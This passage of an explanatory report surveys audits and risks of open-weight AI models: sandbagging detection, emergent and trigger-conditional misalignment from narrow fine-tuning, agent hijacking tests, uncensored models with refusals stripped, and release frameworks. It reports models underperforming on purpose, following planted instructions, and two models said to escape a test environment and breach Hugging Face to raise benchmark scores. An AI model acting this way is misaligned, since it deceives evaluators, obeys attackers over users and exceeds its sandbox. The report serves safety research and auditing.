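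Probes did better than reading transcripts. The auditors fitted them to internal states recorded while each model played an honest or a dishonest character. One sandbagging model had elevated dishonesty scores on many tests, and no other model showed this pattern as consistently. But double negatives also raised the scores, and the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to rely on the signal that correctly pointed to this model.

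In the second stage, the auditors fine-tuned each model on a single solved problem from the relevant test. This clearly exposed the same sandbagging model, but their total rose only to two out of five, no better than guessing. The other sandbagging model underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises with tools, and the auditors ran out of time to set up training for them. Later analysis found that training on one example would have raised its score there by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13, so the gain would have revealed the sandbagging but overstated its size. A model that was not sandbagging gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the auditors continued to suspect it.

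Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on examples of the task being tested. This removed the sandbagging every time, though it didn't reliably identify which models were sandbagging. Two easier methods failed. Training the models not to refuse requests restored none of the lost performance, and training on one task didn't reliably restore performance on another when a model sandbagged only on the second.

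The contest had one team of auditors, and both sandbagging models came from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so the scores of one and two out of five are weak evidence of how often audits fail in general. But Taylor and colleagues published their test models, so other researchers can try new auditing methods on them.

### Emergent misalignment and very small adapters

Researchers call models with a deliberate flaw "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. LoRA suits this work well because researchers can turn the flaw on and off by attaching or removing the adapter, which keeps the unflawed model available as a control.

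The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks whose answers contained unrequested and undisclosed security flaws. The model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to code, while versions trained on secure code did not.

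The size of the effect depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had chosen because they produced interesting behaviour, compared with 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning was enough to discover emergent misalignment, but to study what had changed inside a model, researchers needed access to its weights. In 2025, Turner and colleagues trained open-weight models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), they found emergent misalignment in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models and could produce it with a single rank-one adapter.

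Rank one is the smallest possible adapter. In the earlier formula, a layer's output becomes Wx + B(Ax). With a rank of one, A is a single row and B a single column, so Ax is just one number:

change to the output = (one number that depends on the input) × (one fixed list of numbers, B)

For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, a rank-1 adapter has 8,192 values, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix. It can only push the layer's output in one direction or its opposite, by an amount that depends on the input. Researchers can record that amount for every token and track the vector that sets the direction, B, to see when it turns during training. Turner and colleagues reported that B turned sharply, as though the model had passed fairly suddenly from one kind of behaviour to another.

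Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated this in *An Emergent Mirage* with Qwen2.5-14B and risky financial advice, then alternated training on bad and good advice. They reproduced the misalignment and saw a sudden turn during the first round of training, but not in later rounds. Across the experiment, such turns didn't consistently match changes in behaviour.

In their experiment, about 40 examples of good advice also seemed to restore the model's good behavior after a round of bad advice, and the model stayed well behaved through another round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the team made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again. They studied only one base model, but the result is a reason to be cautious about any claim that a little good data repairs a model.

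A standard test of harmful requests barely detected the misalignment. Rao and colleagues explain that emergent misalignment mainly involves harmful answers to harmless questions. An auditor who measured only refusals could therefore miss it.

#### How general the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, the largest with 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each open-weight model on insecure code and separately on secure code, twice with different seeds, and tested both versions on 240 unfinished sentences. Comparing the two versions separates the effect of the insecure code from the general degradation that any fine-tuning can cause.

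GPT-4o became misaligned when trained on insecure code, but only two of the 12 open-weight models did so in both runs. These were DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion weights. Three others became misaligned in one run. When reckless medical advice replaced the insecure code, all 12 did. Part of the reason may be that many of the test sentences were about safety and harm, so they were closer to this training material. This probably also explains why Turner and colleagues succeeded with small models.

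Schreiber and Goldstein used intermediate versions of open-weight models to look for a remedy for misalignment. They saved each model every five steps and found that it had usually learned to write insecure code before it became broadly misaligned. In the seven runs with the effect, the last safe version had learned 93% of the task on average. With medical training, misalignment appeared early and grew as the models learned the task, so there was no such gap. They report that OpenAI's service didn't provide intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they trained it more gently instead. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

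#### Flaws that appear only in context

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show how a model can pass the usual tests and still be misaligned. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the instructions also told the model to format its answer as a piece of Python code, the rate was 25.0%, and it was 22.3% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code.

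Further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour didn't remove the problem either. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip.

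Auditors can write questions that resemble the training data if they know what is in it, but with only the weights they don't know where to look among a very large number of possible triggers. Internal states might help. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal states before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards, though someone still has to supply the questions.

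Published adapters let other researchers ask questions that the original team didn't. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) used adapters from Turner and colleagues to study whether a model's preference for harmless tasks also affects its predictions of what the user will write. The adapters erased or reversed this bias in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but only moderately reduced it in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The team could compare the same flaws across models without recreating them.

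### Repeating a developer's tests

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 shows how outsiders can check a developer's claims about an open-weight model. CAISI (2026) ran the model on rented chips with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It first repeated one of DeepSeek's published results, on the science test GPQA-Diamond, to make sure that it hadn't set the model up badly. It then used a set of nine benchmarks that it had fixed in advance, so it couldn't choose those that made the model look weak. These are four of the results:

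| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (public science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public programming tasks) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (private programming tasks) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (CAISI's set of hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek had reported that the model performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

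To combine the benchmarks, CAISI treated the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the statistical model estimates both from the results:

chance that model i solves task j = 1 / (1 + e^(δⱼ − θᵢ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task.

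DeepSeek may have tuned its model to well-known public tests, which would explain the weaker results on private ones. The private tests may also be harder, and so show differences that easier tests hide when all three models score 90% or more. An outsider would need the training data to tell how much each explanation contributes. CAISI also ran all agent tasks in a simple standard harness, and a better one might narrow or widen the gap.

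### Agent hijacking and the DeepSeek tests

In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. CAISI has tested for this with AgentDojo, a framework from ETH Zurich that simulates tools for office work, travel, messaging and banking. The tester gives the agent an ordinary task along with data that contains a malicious instruction, then checks whether the agent carries out that instruction.

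In September 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, announced a comparison of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on leading American models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. With a common jailbreak technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

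The ratio of 12 is hard to interpret because the announcement doesn't give the underlying rates. They could be 12% and 1%, or 60% and 5%. An agent with a 12% rate would be usable with care, but one with a 60% rate probably wouldn't be.

It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the models themselves. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran downloaded weights rather than the developer's API, so DeepSeek's own filters were not involved. The announcement doesn't state whether any filters protected the proprietary American models. Separate scores for gpt-oss, an open-weight model among the American ones tested, would have helped show whether the weakness comes from openness or from DeepSeek's training.

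The announcement is openly political. It quotes the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates", and it calls Chinese models "adversary AI". The White House has instructed CAISI to study Chinese models in particular. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, and outsiders can check some of them by downloading the same DeepSeek weights. They can't check results from CAISI's private benchmarks, and the proprietary models used for comparison may become unavailable.

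Later Chinese models may be harder to hijack. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 appeared "potentially more robust" against hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. Resistance to hijacking matters more for an open-weight model than resistance to jailbreaks. People who want harmful answers have a reason to remove a model's refusals, but people who run an agent on their own email want to keep strangers from controlling it. They could still weaken that protection by accident with further training.

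### Testing Kimi K3 before its weights were public

UK AISI and the American CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, when Moonshot was offering it as a service but had not yet released the weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two kinds of task. In the first, models received known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and tried to turn them into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, in any of 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average.

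The second task was to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best models did so six and seven times. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it was easier to attack than a well-run real one.

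Kimi's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The American proprietary models also attempted the attacks, because the institutes had tested them with their system-level safeguards switched off. Government testers got this access by agreement, and ordinary customers can't get it, which supports the argument for secure access. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, however, limited which tests the institutes could run.

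The institutes measured what Kimi K3 could do as released, using prompts and tools. They didn't report fine-tuning it to see what capabilities an attacker could add. After the release, anyone with enough hardware could try fine-tuning it.

### Hardware and missing training data

GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, according to Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*. At two bytes per weight, storing them takes 19 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Full fine-tuning commonly needs about 16 bytes per weight, because the training software also stores the calculated adjustments to the weights and running averages of those adjustments. GLM-5.2 would therefore need almost 12 terabytes, or about 150 such GPUs. Few auditors have that much hardware, though LoRA avoids most of the extra memory.

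Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, observe that this cost limits misuse of the largest open-weight models mainly to people with substantial resources. It limits independent auditing in the same way. The framework comes from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and from Z.ai, which makes the GLM models and so has an interest in how people judge such releases. It lists outside scrutiny as a major benefit of open weights. Casper and colleagues' survey of open-weight risk management supports this, citing the independent safety research that followed the release of DeepSeek R1. But a university group that can afford to work only with an 8-billion-weight model can do much less of this research on a release the size of Kimi K3.

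Tse and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can repeat a model's complete training from its weights alone. Without the training data and code, auditors cannot trace a fault to its source. If an agent leaks confidential files, an auditor with the weights can measure how often it happens and look for the internal states that precede it. But the auditor needs the developer's records to find out whether the agent learned this from bad examples, a faulty reward or ordinary web text. A secure audit of a proprietary model could in principle include those records, and would then reveal more about a fault's source than the weights alone.

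### Whether findings carry over to proprietary models

Emergent misalignment is a useful test because researchers have looked for it in both open-weight and proprietary models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with two large open-weight models, Qwen3 with 235 billion weights and Qwen3.5 with 397 billion. After training on insecure code, all four gave less aligned answers. The sizes of the effects are hard to compare because the researchers trained the GPT models through OpenAI's service and the Qwen models with LoRA adapters through a different one.

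A team that trained only 8-billion-parameter open-weight models on insecure code might have concluded, from results like Schreiber and Goldstein's, that emergent misalignment hardly exists, while a team that used only GPT-4o might have thought it universal. Size and training data seem to matter more here than whether the weights are public, which suggests that researchers who want to learn about large proprietary models should use the largest open-weight models they can afford.

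Outsiders can't fine-tune GPT-6, Gemini 4 or the current Claude models through ordinary services, so they can't check whether the newest proprietary models react to narrow training as GPT-4o did. The developers can check this, and so could an auditor with secure access. The datasets and tests from the open-weight experiments already exist, so repeating the training on a current proprietary model would mostly require permission.

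## Modified open-weight models in circulation: counts, tests and reported misuse

Hobbyists, companies and criminals remove safeguards from open-weight models, as researchers do. Many of them publish the modified models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. They often label these versions "uncensored" or "abliterated", a slang term for a model that has lost its ability to refuse.

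### How many there are

At least four counts of modified open-weight models have been published. The latest is in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer. The others are in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (from the company 10a Labs, 2026), *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *Uncensored AI in the Wild*.

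| Source | Period | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | To March 2025 | Models without effective safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | 2025 | Repositories of models with altered safeguards | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Repositories of modified models, copies, mixtures and related datasets | 12,360 |
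| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with a tag such as "uncensored" | More than 6,500 |

A repository is a page holding one set of files, so several repositories can contain the same model. Only 3,471 of the 12,360 repositories in 10a Labs' count hold original modified models. Another 8,164 hold compressed copies that run on ordinary computers, 547 hold mixtures of several models, and 178 hold datasets for removing safeguards. The drop to 6,500 in July therefore doesn't mean that modified models were disappearing.

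Nobody has tested all these models, because there are too many. Hugging Face already had about 700,000 language models in June 2024, and Lin and colleagues estimate that each takes at least ten minutes to install. One machine would need more than 13 years just to install them all. The counts rely instead on what uploaders write about their models.

The July figure depends entirely on tags. An uploader can tag a model "uncensored" to attract attention even if it still refuses many requests, and can leave the tag off a model that refuses nothing. Stokel-Walker doesn't say who did the counting.

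10a Labs searched for 55 terms in several languages and added everything published by 15 known producers. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 results and rejected 30% as irrelevant. Nobody checked a sample of its decisions by hand, so its error rate is unknown.

Lin and colleagues used the relationships between models to identify uncensored ones. A model made by training an uncensored one on harmful text is probably uncensored too, whatever its label. They started with 1,218 models they had already labelled and used a machine-learning method to extend these judgments across a network of 17,104 models. They then tested a random 84 of the models the method had identified as uncensored. All 84 were, so the share of wrongly included models is probably below 4%.

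However, Lin and colleagues define "uncensored" by how a model behaves, so their total includes models that nobody modified. Their most downloaded example is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that its developer released without safeguards. The total is a reasonable estimate of how many unprotected models people could download, but it overstates how many had their safeguards removed.

By any of these counts, modified models are a small part of Hugging Face. The security researcher Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site in November 2026 (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). Even 12,360 modified models would be less than 0.4% of that total.

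Production has sped up, though. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original modified models a month until a tool released in late 2025 reduced the work to a single command, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. Models with 3 to 8 billion weights, which fit on a laptop, make up 41% of all entries. The typical modified model is therefore far weaker than the best open-weight models, but people have modified some of the strongest, including GLM-5.3.

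### Downloads and applications

The models that Lin and colleagues identified had been downloaded about 179 million times in total, an average of 15,461 each. Seven of the ten most downloaded are the developers' original releases from the Mistral, GPT-Neo and GPT-J families, and these seven account for about 40% of all downloads. Only 8% of the models had been downloaded more than 10,000 times.

Download counts are also a poor measure of use. An automated system may fetch the same file every day, while a company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of people. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the use of open models, describes the historical download data as prone to large, unexplained swings. Its count of derived models leaves out re-uploads made for running models locally, which is sensible for measuring new development but would exclude most of what 10a Labs counted.

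Applications are somewhat better evidence, because someone has at least built something with the model. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing software 16% each. 10a Labs classified 411 projects (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that depends on the safeguards being missing. It called the rest ambiguous.

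New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 in late 2025. The increase began before the new tool multiplied the number of models available. One family of models powers 30% of the applications, mainly because a popular program for running models locally offers it by default. The number of modified models on Hugging Face is therefore a poor guide to how many people use them. A malicious project on GitHub may also have no users beyond its author.

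### Hugging Face's rules and removals

Hugging Face bans content that is designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, or that attempts to generate malicious code, according to the clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Hugging Face also bans all sexual material involving minors, and requires uploaders to reduce the risk that others will use their models to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terrorist material. It can moderate other models case by case, but ConductAtlas notes that the policy doesn't set criteria for doing so.

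A model that has only had its refusals removed is hard to classify, because it will write malware if asked but its maker may not have designed it for that. In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker explicitly advertised for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the maker still had other models on the site labelled "unrestricted" or "abliterated", and that other people were still advertising models for cyberattacks. Hugging Face didn't tell him why it had removed that model and not the others.

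Lin and colleagues report that Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the models in their study as violating its policy. They base this on a "Not For All Audiences" label, which Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes as a way to help people avoid violent and sexual content they didn't ask for. The figure is therefore the share of models with a content warning, and the true rate of enforcement could be higher or lower.

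A third of the modified models that Lin and colleagues found on Hugging Face had spread to five other leading platforms. After the site Civitai announced a ban on image models that generate pictures of real people, users saved those models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

Removal may still reduce casual use. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip out safeguards themselves, but that offering the finished models to everyone is different. Just three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies in 10a Labs' data, and one of them has since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs argues that its 936 models remain available as copies elsewhere, but it doesn't measure how many people still find them.

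### How modified models answer harmful requests

A model's label and lineage can suggest that it will answer harmful requests, but confirming this requires a test. In tests by Lin and colleagues, uncensored models answered 69% of harmful requests without a refusal, compared with 23% for models with safeguards. For requests about malware, the figures were 89% and 30%. The researchers counted any answer that contained none of 227 typical refusal phrases, so evasive or useless answers could count as successes. Two other language models then rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. The uncensored models averaged above 4, and the models with safeguards averaged below 2.

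According to 10a Labs, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that modified models complied with 74% of unsafe requests, a similar rate. Many models labeled "uncensored" evidently still refuse some requests.

Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models, 23 open-weight and four proprietary, in a 2026 pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. Two of the open-weight models were versions that third parties had stripped of safeguards and published. The organisation lists 152 ways terrorists could misuse AI, and the pilot covered 26 of them.

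The testers wrote three versions of each request. One stated a harmful purpose, one gave no purpose, and one claimed the user was a researcher. They graded nearly 2,500 answers for willingness and for "uplift", meaning useful help beyond what a person could find with ordinary searches. To judge uplift, they had an agent run equivalent web searches and compared the results with the model's answer.

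| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Full refusals | 57% |
| Warnings followed by the requested content | 15% |
| Answers that gave real help beyond a search | About a third |
| Compliance when the user stated a harmful purpose | 17% |
| Compliance when the user claimed to be a researcher | 42% |
| Compliance of the two stripped models | 89% and 100% |

Changing only the stated purpose more than doubled compliance. Compliance also varied by subject. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about avoiding detection, planning with agents and autonomous operations. This suggests that developers have focused more on restricting dangerous information than on restricting help with carrying out a plan, which is a particular concern for agents.

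The two stripped models complied much more often than average, but they don't explain the overall results. Leaving them out would lower the share of answers that weren't full refusals from 43% to about 39%, assuming every model answered the same number of requests. To measure the effect of the modification, each stripped model has to be compared with its own original, because there is less refusal to remove from a model that already complied often.

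Openness didn't determine the ranking among models with their safeguards intact. The safest were Claude, a proprietary model from Anthropic, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. Each model gave roughly 90 answers, so the margin of error on its compliance rate can reach 10 percentage points, and small differences in rank mean little.

Tech Against Terrorism calls its figures lower bounds because the testers asked each question only once. They didn't rephrase refused requests, try jailbreaks or build up to a harmful question over several turns, so a persistent user would probably get more out of the same models. But grading errors could still make the uplift figure too high, and the results for 26 kinds of misuse may not hold for the other 126. The pilot also didn't test agents with tools.

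### Documented misuse of open-weight models

Lin and colleagues looked for commercial services built on uncensored models. They examined 188 websites that appeared to offer uncensored text and confirmed such a model behind 52 of them. Of those 52, 37 offered sexual role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. Some of the role-play content people make with uncensored models involves child sexual abuse. Lin and colleagues also found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced users were teaching newcomers to build cheap substitutes for criminal chatbots.

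Most of the 52 sites also offered proprietary models or models with safeguards, so the fact that a harmful service offers an uncensored model doesn't prove that this model produced the harm.

In the best-documented cyber case of 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker connected a DeepSeek model to an open-source agent and gave it orders through Telegram. When a first attack failed, the agent searched for other serious flaws by itself and chose new targets. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated the case, and Poireault (2026) summarises its findings in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*.

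The agent's attempts to exploit those flaws failed because the targets had login requirements or safer settings. The attacks that had some success, including one that stole data, were manual. Unit 42 concluded that the campaign had limited impact and didn't fully compromise any intended target, but that the hacker had a working system for autonomous attacks and was improving it.

Poireault doesn't report that the hacker modified the DeepSeek model or ran it privately. The case therefore confirms that a model from an open-weight developer was misused, but not that fine-tuning or the lack of a provider made the misuse possible. The hacker also tried several other Chinese models and made limited use of Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

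Evidence about larger groups is less specific. According to Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated hackers had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and malware development. TeamT5 couldn't always identify which model they used. The hackers may also have had more staff or new orders over the same period, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of AI or of open-weight models.

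Modified models can also harm the people who download them. Düzgün found five repositories on Hugging Face with malicious files, and at least four of them advertised models without safeguards. Two contained a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of the computer. The other three were designed to make coding agents download and run a script, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face had disabled all five by November 29, but one of the files was still available from another host.

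The figure of more than 2,400 victims in Düzgün's title is a count of downloads. In the main campaign, the attacker hid the trojan at the end of the model file and later made the model print the command to unpack it. Someone who downloaded the file but never ran that command might not have been infected.

### Misuse that providers can see

Providers of proprietary models can monitor use, so they can publish analyses of misuse. Bengio and colleagues draw on such analyses by AI companies when they write that criminals and state-associated groups use AI in cyber operations. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, it emerged in September 2026 that someone had used Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons.

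If the same person had run an open-weight model privately, investigators would have had to find the computer, catch the person some other way or see the conversations online. Unit 42 could describe the DeepSeek attack in detail because it had seen a session of the hacker's agent. The important difference is whether a model runs on a monitored service, as some open-weight models do.

This makes it misleading to compare the number of reported cases. For either kind of model,

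reported cases = actual cases × share that someone detects, traces to a model and publishes

Suppose criminals misuse proprietary models 200 times and open-weight models 1,000 times. If 10% of the first group and 1% of the second become public, there will be 20 reports about proprietary models and 10 about open-weight ones. Proprietary models will seem to be misused twice as often, although open-weight models were misused five times as often. Reports could instead exaggerate the relative misuse of open-weight models if, for example, journalists search Hugging Face while a provider doesn't disclose what it finds.

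A lack of misuse reports is also weaker evidence against misuse for open-weight models than for proprietary ones. If 50 cases have occurred and each has an independent 1% chance of becoming public, the chance that none becomes public is about 61%. If each has a 20% chance, it is about 1 in 70,000. A lack of reports is therefore moderately reassuring when a provider monitors well and publishes its findings, but it is very little evidence that models on private computers aren't being misused.

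Case collections also rarely include the number of users. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI provided operational help, involving at least 11 tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. Calculating a rate of misuse from these cases would require knowing how many people used each tool. Cases that come to light through arrests and trials also reflect what people did months or years earlier.

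Better tracing could narrow the difference in visibility. Bengio and colleagues describe methods for giving a model an identifying behaviour, hiding a pattern in its weights, and determining whether one model was made from another. These might let an investigator link a seized file or a suspicious service to its source. Making the marks survive further training is an unsolved problem, and even a perfect mark wouldn't reveal what someone does with a model in private.

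### Defensive and ordinary use

Open-weight models also help defenders. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems while looking for information that would raise their scores on a cybersecurity benchmark. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to investigate and contain the breach (Shen, 2026, *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*). We can't tell from one incident how often defenders use open-weight models this way, but it is as well documented as most of the misuse cases.

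Security professionals have a reason to want models that don't refuse requests, since looking for a flaw in one's own system can resemble preparing an attack. In a Taiwanese news report, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), Woodward accepts that such models are effective defensive tools. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a tool for removing safeguards, says that most demand comes from legitimate research. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, replies that the benefits don't outweigh the risks.

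Weidmann has a stake in the answer, and nobody has the records to check it. Outsiders can't observe private use, whether it is legitimate research or crime. The GitHub data don't settle the question either, because 10a Labs calls 75% of the applications ambiguous, and those could serve either purpose.

Much ordinary use of open-weight models doesn't involve removing safeguards. Bengio and colleagues mention adapting models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. Such uses seldom appear in studies of uncensored models or reports on cybercrime, so neither source is enough to estimate what share of all use is harmful.

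## Release decisions and legal duties when others can modify the model

Developers can't monitor or recall an open-weight model after release, so they have to settle most safety questions beforehand, largely by their own rules. The EU also imposes legal duties on developers of large models, including open-weight ones, and in rare cases on people who modify them.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

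In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a procedure for deciding whether to release a model's weights. Tse and colleagues apply it only to models near the frontier, to avoid burdening smaller open projects. They cover misuse and accidents but leave out loss of control, because they see no substantial evidence that open release increases that risk.

The developer weighs the conditions in which people will run the model, who might cause harm with it, and what it can do against how well society can withstand the harm. A release is unacceptable when the first three outweigh the fourth. The developer makes this judgment as a whole, without a formula. A model that is too dangerous to release this year might be acceptable later, for example once DNA suppliers screen their orders more thoroughly.

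To judge who might cause harm, the framework sorts people into four tiers.

| Tier | What they can do with the weights |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the model as they find it, with published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools |
| Skilled developers | Modify it on a single machine with LoRA and other public tools |
| Professional teams | Fine-tune it fully, edit it and build agents around it |
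| Well-resourced actors | Work with expertise, private data and computing power comparable to a developer's |

The tiers affect each other, because one professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified model for ordinary users. For the largest models, hardware still limits who can run the modified version. GLM-5.3 takes up 1,508 gigabytes uncompressed and 217 gigabytes in its most compressed version (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). But a criminal can rent the hardware or pay to use a copy that someone else runs.

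### A lower danger threshold for open weights

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a proprietary one. Other people can make it more capable through fine-tuning, more people can try to misuse it, and no provider can stop them.

In an invented example, a company refuses to offer a proprietary model that scores 60 or higher on a hacking test. For an open-weight model, it lowers the limit for the model as released to 45, subtracting 10 points because fine-tuning could add that many to the score and another 5 because nobody will monitor use.

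Now suppose the company has already run a worst-case evaluation in which its fine-tuned version scored 52. The right limit is 55, because only the deduction for missing monitoring still applies, so the model passes. Comparing 52 with 45 would count the effect of fine-tuning twice. A developer using this rule therefore has to be clear about which version it measured.

Tse and colleagues don't say how large the margin should be, so two developers could apply the rule to the same model and reach opposite decisions. Simulated tampering, which they describe as a way to get an upper bound on what an attacker could extract, gives only a lower bound, like any search for the worst case. This is another reason for a margin.

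### Three risk zones

The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for versions with the safeguards removed | Publish the weights, with documentation and some monitoring afterwards |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take extra measures | Release in stages, limit access to vetted people, or offer only an API while evaluation continues |
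| Red | Past a "red line" in an area such as biological or cyber attacks | Suspend or postpone the release |

Release decisions are hardest in the yellow zone. With a proprietary model, a developer can manage this level of risk by checking customers' identities and filtering their requests, but neither measure works once the weights are public. Moving from limited access to a full release is therefore safe only if something has lowered the risk in the meantime, for example if software makers have fixed the flaws that the model can find. Extra refusal training is a much weaker reason for a full release, since fine-tuning can remove it.

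If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, Tse and colleagues offer only "ecosystem-level responses", meaning action by hosting platforms, defenders and others who don't control the existing copies.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues use Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as their example of staged release. Z.ai announced the model on August 14, 2026, and withheld the weights while selected security partners tested it in controlled settings. It then widened access and published the weights on August 28.

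Z.ai writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, but later training alone raised its score on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, from 24.4 to 54.4. This supports the framework's rule that developers should test again whenever they materially change a model's training, tools or form of release.

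The case also shows how hard the framework is to apply. Tse and colleagues want the most intensive testing, including outside audits, for open-weight models that exceed the best proprietary ones, and lighter measures for those well below. In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Anthropic's Fable 5 at finding flaws (84.5 against 83.8) but much worse at exploiting them (54.4 against 78.0), so it falls into both categories. It was also a large step beyond what people could already download, since the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 32.2 on the exploitation test.

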